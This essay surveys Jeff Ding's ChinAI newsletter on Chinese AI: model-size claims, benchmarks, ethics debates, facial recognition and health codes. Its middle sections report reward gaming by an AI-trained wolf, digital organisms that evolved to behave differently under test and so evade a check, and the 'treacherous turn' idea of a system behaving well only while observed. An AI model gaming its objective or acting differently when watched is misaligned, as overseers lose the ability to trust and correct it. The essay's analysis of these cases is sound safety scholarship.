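Ding and Xiao found other problems with the comparison. Wu Dao 2.0 was a family of separate models, although press reports implied that one system could do everything from writing text to predicting how proteins fold. The family included a language model, the 4-billion-parameter image generator CogView, and M6, an earlier text-and-image model by Alibaba and Tsinghua. BAAI claimed record scores on nine international benchmarks, but results can depend on how testers word their prompts, so the scores were not necessarily comparable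 with GPT-3's. No paper clearly described the 1.75-trillion-parameter model, so outsiders had little to check.

English-language reports had meanwhile treated Wu Dao as proof of "bigger, stronger, faster AI from China", in the words of a Forbes headline. Ding had described the same mistake in 2018, when headlines about Chinese spending on AI hid the problems inside Tencent. This time the exaggeration began with BAAI's own announcement in Chinese, so a faster translation would not have corrected it. Readers also needed an explanation of what the number meant.

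### Baidu's language tests

If a model's size is a poor measure of its ability, researchers need good tests, and in 2021 there were fewer of them for Chinese than for English. ChinAI #173, published early in 2022, covered Baidu's attempt to supply some. In 2020 the company and two Chinese computing societies had launched Qianyan, "a thousand words", a project to build open datasets for natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Developers can use these collections of texts or questions to train a model or compare it with others. Baidu gathered the datasets, competitions and public rankings on a website called Language Understanding and Generation Evaluation, or LUGE.

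The tests cover a range of language tasks. Baidu also ran some of them at events, including a workshop with Huawei and Google on simultaneous translation. Fourteen other organisations, including Tsinghua, Meituan and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, helped build the datasets. Universities and research institutes submitted 57 percent of the entries, and companies submitted 21 percent. Downloads more than doubled between the first and third quarters of 2021.

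Large models were changing what the tests needed to measure. Baidu now wanted to test whether one model could handle several tasks at once and connect language with sound and video. It also wanted to test whether models were trustworthy, by which it meant reliable when inputs vary, interpretable, and factually accurate.

Ding ended by questioning the project's progress. Baidu had promised 100 datasets within three years, and there were 36. It had until 2023 to keep its promise but would have to work much faster. He also asked whether the project might serve Baidu at the expense of other Chinese researchers. The worry was reasonable, because Baidu was building its own large models, called ERNIE, and a company that helps write the tests can favour the skills its models already have. But Baidu had no monopoly on such tests. Ding and Xiao later named two other collections, CLUE and CUGE, as among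 the most widely used for large Chinese models.

Finally, he asked whether the work on trustworthiness would bring more attention to governance and ethics, which many observers thought Chinese language researchers neglected. Baidu's definition gives little reason to expect this, because a model can be robust and factually accurate and still treat women unfairly or help someone write propaganda.

### The review of 26 models

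Ding and Xiao's review came out in April 2023 and covers 26 large Chinese models released between 2020 and 2022. They chose the models they considered most significant by size and the computation used in training, and recorded who built and funded each one, what data and chips it used, how it scored, and who could use it. They also interviewed researchers at leading Chinese laboratories and read discussions on WeChat and Zhihu and in the mainstream press.

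They concluded that the best Chinese models were not far behind Western ones. Baidu's ERNIE 3.0, for example, had set a record on SuperGLUE, an English-language benchmark. Inspur's Yuan 1.0 had 245 billion parameters and took slightly more compute to train than GPT-3. But Yuan 1.0 appeared in October 2021, almost a year and a half after GPT-3, so matching it was less of an achievement by then.

Part of the argument for this conclusion is weak. Ding and Xiao use parameter counts as a rough proxy for performance, and their examples include BaGuaLu, a mixture-of-experts model with 14.5 trillion parameters. Their criticism of the Wu Dao coverage should have made them more careful here. They add that the race for size slowed after the British laboratory DeepMind showed with its Chinchilla model that more training data can matter as much as more parameters. Some of their estimates of training compute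 are also inconsistent. For Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, the figure in the text is about seven times the one in the table of models.

The evidence on who built the models is firmer. BAAI, Peng Cheng Lab and Zhejiang Lab, which all had government sponsors, brought universities and companies together and often supplied money or computers. The Chinese state had traditionally paid for research through grants to scientists, and Ding and Xiao think that the new laboratories may suit large models better because training is so expensive. In April 2022 BAAI had to admit that one of its collaborations, a 200-page survey of large models with nearly 100 co-authors, contained plagiarised sections. Journalists suspected that senior researchers had passed the writing to graduate students, some of whom had as little as a week to write a whole section.

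Pride in domestic technology was common in the Chinese discussion. Huawei advertised that PanGu-α relied on Chinese chips and software, and a BAAI expert warned that OpenAI's refusal to offer GPT-3 in China could become a "technological blockade". But the developers of only 3 of the 26 models explicitly said they had trained them without Nvidia chips. This is consistent with CAICT's figure for the Chinese market and suggests that the most patriotic projects were unusual.

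Ding and Xiao's most useful finding, on the question Ding had raised in #173, is that the paper or official announcement discussed ethics or governance in 12 of the 26 cases, mostly bias, misuse or the environmental impact of training. Inspur's researchers, for instance, showed how a user could steer Yuan 1.0 into claiming that women's social status depends on their fertility. The M6-10T paper warned about fake news and admitted that not all harmful material could be removed from the training data. This contradicts the common Western view, which Clark had expressed in March 2021, that papers from Chinese organisations typically leave out bias and ethics.

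The count does not show whether Chinese researchers paid less attention to ethics than Western ones, because Ding and Xiao did not count Western papers in the same way. They also warn against taking such passages at face value. A sentence about carbon emissions counts as a discussion of ethics even if the authors mainly wanted to save money on electricity.

The developers' handling of access is better evidence of their concern. In January 2023 Ding and Xiao applied to use the four models and platforms that they found open to the public. Inspur and the developers of GLM-130B, a model from Tsinghua and BAAI, asked applicants who they were and what they planned to do. Baidu's platform and BAAI's Wu Dao platform did not screen users this way, but the terms of all four banned harmful content.

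### CAICT's later work on safety

CAICT has since begun to test AI models itself. It released its first safety evaluations in April 2024. The 2025 report covered in #343 includes tests in which all 15 models gave false or invented information more than 10 percent of the time. In that issue, Ding repeated his earlier view that the tests were becoming narrower. He withdrew it in ChinAI #351, in March 2026, because he had overlooked detailed tests of 15 coding models, two of which CAICT had rated high-risk.

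## Debates on AI ethics and safety

In 2021, Clark complained that Chinese AI papers left out ethics. Ding had for years disputed a stronger version of this view, that China had little discussion of AI ethics or safety at all. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) listed it as one of four common myths. Ding's main evidence was the Tencent book he had been translating. One chapter discussed the Asilomar principles, guidelines that AI researchers had agreed on in California in 2017, and called for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI. Chinese researchers were also helping to translate guidance on ethical design from the engineering association IEEE. Ding admitted that other leading figures in Chinese AI dismissed calls for regulation and philosophizing.

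Later in 2018, Ding gave a whole issue of ChinAI to an essay by Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. In *The Bostrom of China?*, Ding compared him to Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who had warned about machines far more intelligent than people. Zhao's near-term worries were self-driving cars, unemployment, AI weapons and people growing apart from one another. He also thought that superintelligence could threaten human existence, and he set conditions for building it safely. Humans would need a new kind of world politics and practically unlimited energy, so that they did not have to compete with the machines for it. An AI system would also need a sort of bomb inside it that would destroy it if it tried to modify its own programming. This safeguard rests on the strong assumption that a superintelligence could not disable the bomb first.

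In his essay looking back on 2018, Ding also cited Zhou Zhihua, the head of a leading AI laboratory at Nanjing University. Zhou had argued that researchers should stay away from strong AI, meaning AI with something like general human intelligence, even if it proved possible.

A few examples are enough to refute the claim that nobody in China discussed these things. But Zhao and Zhou were prominent men with easy access to publishers, and their essays are little guide to what anyone else thought. Ding said in a podcast interview that discussions of technology and national power often overlooked how the Chinese public thinks about technology (Wiblin and Harris, 2020, *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream, and what we get wrong*). A year later, he got some material on that question from a computer game.

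### The wolf and the rock

A game in which an AI-controlled wolf hunts sheep first appeared in ChinAI in March 2021, in the reading list of issue #136, *China's Tech Industry and Carbon Neutrality*. Its designers wanted the wolf to catch as many sheep as possible. After many rounds of training, the wolf instead ran into a rock and killed itself. Ding wrote that this "somehow" earned more points than failing to catch any sheep. That summer, he translated an article about the story by the Chinese technology site Xinzhiyuan for issue #148, *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*. The issue gives the scoring rule.

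The wolf's software learned by trial and error, shifting towards whatever movements had earned more points. Catching a sheep earned 10 points and running into a rock cost 1. Every second without a catch cost another 0.1, presumably to make the wolf hurry. Some possible results are:

| What the wolf does | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Catches a sheep after 20 seconds | 10 − (20 × 0.1) | +8 |
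| Hits a rock after 1 second | −1 − (1 × 0.1) | −1.1 |
| Hunts for 20 seconds and catches nothing | −(20 × 0.1) | −2 |

A wolf loses 1 point for crashing into a rock, the same as it loses in 10 seconds of unsuccessful hunting. If a wolf is already beside a rock and would hunt unsuccessfully for more than 10 seconds, it scores higher by crashing.

The wolf might succeed. Suppose it can hunt for another *s* seconds and has a probability *p* of catching one sheep at the end of that time. Hunting then earns 10*p* − 0.1*s* points on average, while crashing earns −1, so hunting is better only if *p* is greater than 0.01*s* − 0.1. With 20 seconds left, the wolf needs more than a 10 percent chance of a catch, and with 30 seconds left, more than 20 percent. An untrained wolf could easily have had a worse chance than that.

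Ding called this a misspecified system. An objective is misspecified when its scoring rule rewards behaviour the designers did not want. Just before the wolf story in #136, he had recommended *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, an introduction by Tim Rudner and Helen Toner for CSET. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* uses "specification" to mean defining a system's goal so that its behaviour matches what its operator intends. The wolf's designers intended it to hunt, but their rule gave a better score for giving up than for hunting badly.

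By this standard the wolf is a fairly mild case. The rule favours hunting for any wolf that is reasonably good at it, because even a wolf that takes 100 seconds to catch a sheep breaks even, which is better than hitting a rock. This wolf learned to crash before it learned to hunt, and dying early left it little time to practise. One of the designers, who used the name Sdust, said in a video that the main problem was too little training. The first attempts had used 20,000 iterations, and the wolf learned to catch sheep when the designers trained it for longer.

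More training would not have helped in another case that Ding quoted in #148. The computer scientist Charles Ofria was simulating the evolution of digital organisms and wanted to stop them from replicating too fast. After each mutation, his program measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop replicating in the test and resume outside it. When Ofria randomized the test's inputs to make it harder to detect, they evolved to speed up their replication only some of the time, so some still got through. Because the program selected for slow replication only during the test, further evolution made the organisms better at evading it.

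The case was one of 28 examples of unpredictable AI behaviour in a thread on Zhihu. Ding had found the thread through an English-language blog post by Luke Muehlhauser about "treacherous turns", in which an AI system behaves well while it is weak or under observation and later turns against the people in charge of it.

### Why the wolf became popular

Most of the Weibo comments that Xinzhiyuan collected were about work. Many people saw their own burnout in the wolf, and one wrote that its training explained why so many young people no longer wanted to work hard. Another compared the wolves to temporary workers, who lost some of their youth every second, and the sheep to the promotions, bonuses and attractive, rich spouse they would never get. Running into the rock stood for *tangping*, or "lying flat", the popular term for refusing overtime and dropping out of the competition.

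The comparison works because the game has a small, certain penalty for quitting and a steadily growing penalty for trying and failing, so someone who expects never to catch a sheep is right to stop early. This understandably appealed to readers in the year that others were joining the Douban group against technology dependence. Some readers also asked why the designers had set up the rewards this way, a technical question that can also be asked of employers.

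Ding wrote that people had often asked him whether anyone in China talked about technical AI safety, and that he now had an easy response: "Yes, and moreover, it's gone viral." The joke is an overstatement. The wolf went viral mainly as a story about overwork, and people could share it without any interest in how to specify an AI system's goal. The Zhihu thread is better evidence of interest in safety, since its contributors had collected the failures because the failures themselves interested them. But one thread doesn't show how many Chinese researchers were working on the problem.

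### Memes and facial recognition

ChinAI had already taken a lighter look at AI in issue #144, *Artificial Challenged Intelligence*, which featured a collection of AI-failure memes from a humour blogger with more than 30 million followers on Weibo. One shows a large street display of the kind used to shame jaywalkers, where the system has flagged a face in a bus advertisement as a suspected lawbreaker. In another, a school's facial recognition system has labelled a dog a "stranger", and the caption says the school has permanently blacklisted it.

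Ding used the memes to argue that Chinese people have mixed views of AI, as people do elsewhere. The state broadcaster CCTV had used the same insulting pun on "artificial intelligence" in a post, so mocking bad AI was clearly acceptable. The memes about cameras mock surveillance as incompetent, and readers could laugh at them whether or not they objected to being watched.

Ding cited a survey by Kostka and colleagues on attitudes to facial recognition in four countries. Only 17 percent of Chinese respondents supported its use by private companies, compared with 30 percent of Americans. This contradicts the idea that Chinese people don't mind facial recognition, at least when companies use it, though the figures don't measure attitudes to police use.

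A ten-minute report on CCTV's annual consumer rights show in March 2021 also targeted private companies. It revealed that security cameras in chain stores across the country were using facial recognition to collect shoppers' personal information without their knowledge or consent. Viewers were furious with the companies. In #136 Ding recommended an account of the affair by Zeyi Yang of Protocol, who saw the reaction as another case of grassroots resistance to surveillance technology. Yang also pointed out the unremarked irony that Beijing was "both the critic and perpetrator of mass surveillance".

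Ding's essay on 2018 gives an example of the second role. Two of China's best-known facial recognition companies, SenseTime and Megvii, were involved in the government's security campaign in Xinjiang, and in 2017 Megvii became an official technical supporter of a police video laboratory there. Ding added that the quality of the technology, the cost of cameras and a lack of computing power still limited continuous tracking. CCTV's report didn't threaten the companies' security work. Shoppers' anger was real, but a state broadcaster had chosen the target, and Chinese media were much freer to expose a shop's cameras than a police force's.

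### Health codes

During the pandemic, an app could determine whether someone was allowed to leave home. Zhao Litao (2022), in *China's Health Code*, explains that Hangzhou and Shenzhen had introduced health code apps by mid-February 2020. A green code allowed people to move around, a yellow code required seven days of quarantine at home, and a red code required 14, with some local differences. The software assigned colours using what people declared about their health and travel, along with data held by public services.

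Some Chinese writers saw the danger within weeks. TechNode (2020) published translated commentary that April in which one writer argued, from the idea of a social contract, that people should keep their freedom unless they break a law everyone has agreed to. If an app could take that freedom away, the writer argued, every citizen needed to understand its rules, and anyone with a red code deserved to know why. The writer also wanted the system to keep a human element, however automated it became, to prevent a "digital Leviathan", after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for an all-powerful state.

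In June 2022, local authorities appeared to use health codes to stop a protest. Regulators had frozen accounts at several regional banks, and depositors had been demonstrating in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, since late May. Hundreds travelled there in June to demand their money, and many of their codes turned red when they tried to enter railway stations and hotels. The political scientist Patricia Thornton writes that the codes kept many would-be protesters away. Several thousand depositors gathered at a later demonstration, where police and men in white shirts beat many of them.

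That month ChinAI featured an article by privacy reporters at the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily, who had tried to find out who was responsible. The provincial health commission told them that Henan's big data office assigned codes to people arriving from other provinces. The big data office denied this and said the local authorities did it. Nobody at Zhengzhou's big data office answered the phone. Ding commented that the system looked smoothly integrated from outside but hid a good deal of bureaucratic confusion. He may well have been right, but confusion would also have been convenient for officials who didn't want to admit what they had done.

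The law professors in the article bluntly called for limits on the codes. Wang Xixin of Peking University said that using them for anything but disease control was an abuse of power, and warned that they could become a "social stability maintenance code" and a weapon for local governments. Lao Dongyan of Tsinghua wanted officials to delete the data a month after collecting it. Xu Ke, of the University of International Business and Economics, compared the codes to a medicine that becomes a poison if taken for too long, and said that they should disappear once the epidemic was over or had eased. Wang and Lao appealed to the government's own interests as well as to citizens' rights, arguing that people who distrusted the codes would also lose faith in its epidemic controls.

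State media agreed with much of this. *State media leading backlash against local abuse of China's health codes*, an account of the case in the newsletter Pekingnology, describes them as strong critics of using the codes for government purposes other than controlling Covid. As with the shop cameras, the state criticised surveillance while practising it, but this time the offenders were local officials, and blaming Zhengzhou left the national system in place.

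ChinAI returned to the subject in November 2022 with issue #203, *A Critique of Health Codes as the Digital Leviathan*, whose title echoes the warning from April 2020. Most health code checks ended in December 2022, when China abandoned its zero-Covid policy. That policy change is enough to explain why the checks ended, and the translated criticism is not evidence that the professors persuaded anyone in government.

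China's later rules on AI ethics are equally hard to trace to any of these debates. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reported in April 2026 that ten government departments had issued trial rules for ethics reviews, which are to focus on human well-being, fairness, and whether systems are controllable and trustworthy. An earlier draft, MIIT's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025), required organisations doing potentially risky AI work to use their own review committee or an outside centre, and cited existing science laws and ethics rules as its basis. *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026) reported that the industry ministry was organising ethics reviews in several cities by August 2026.
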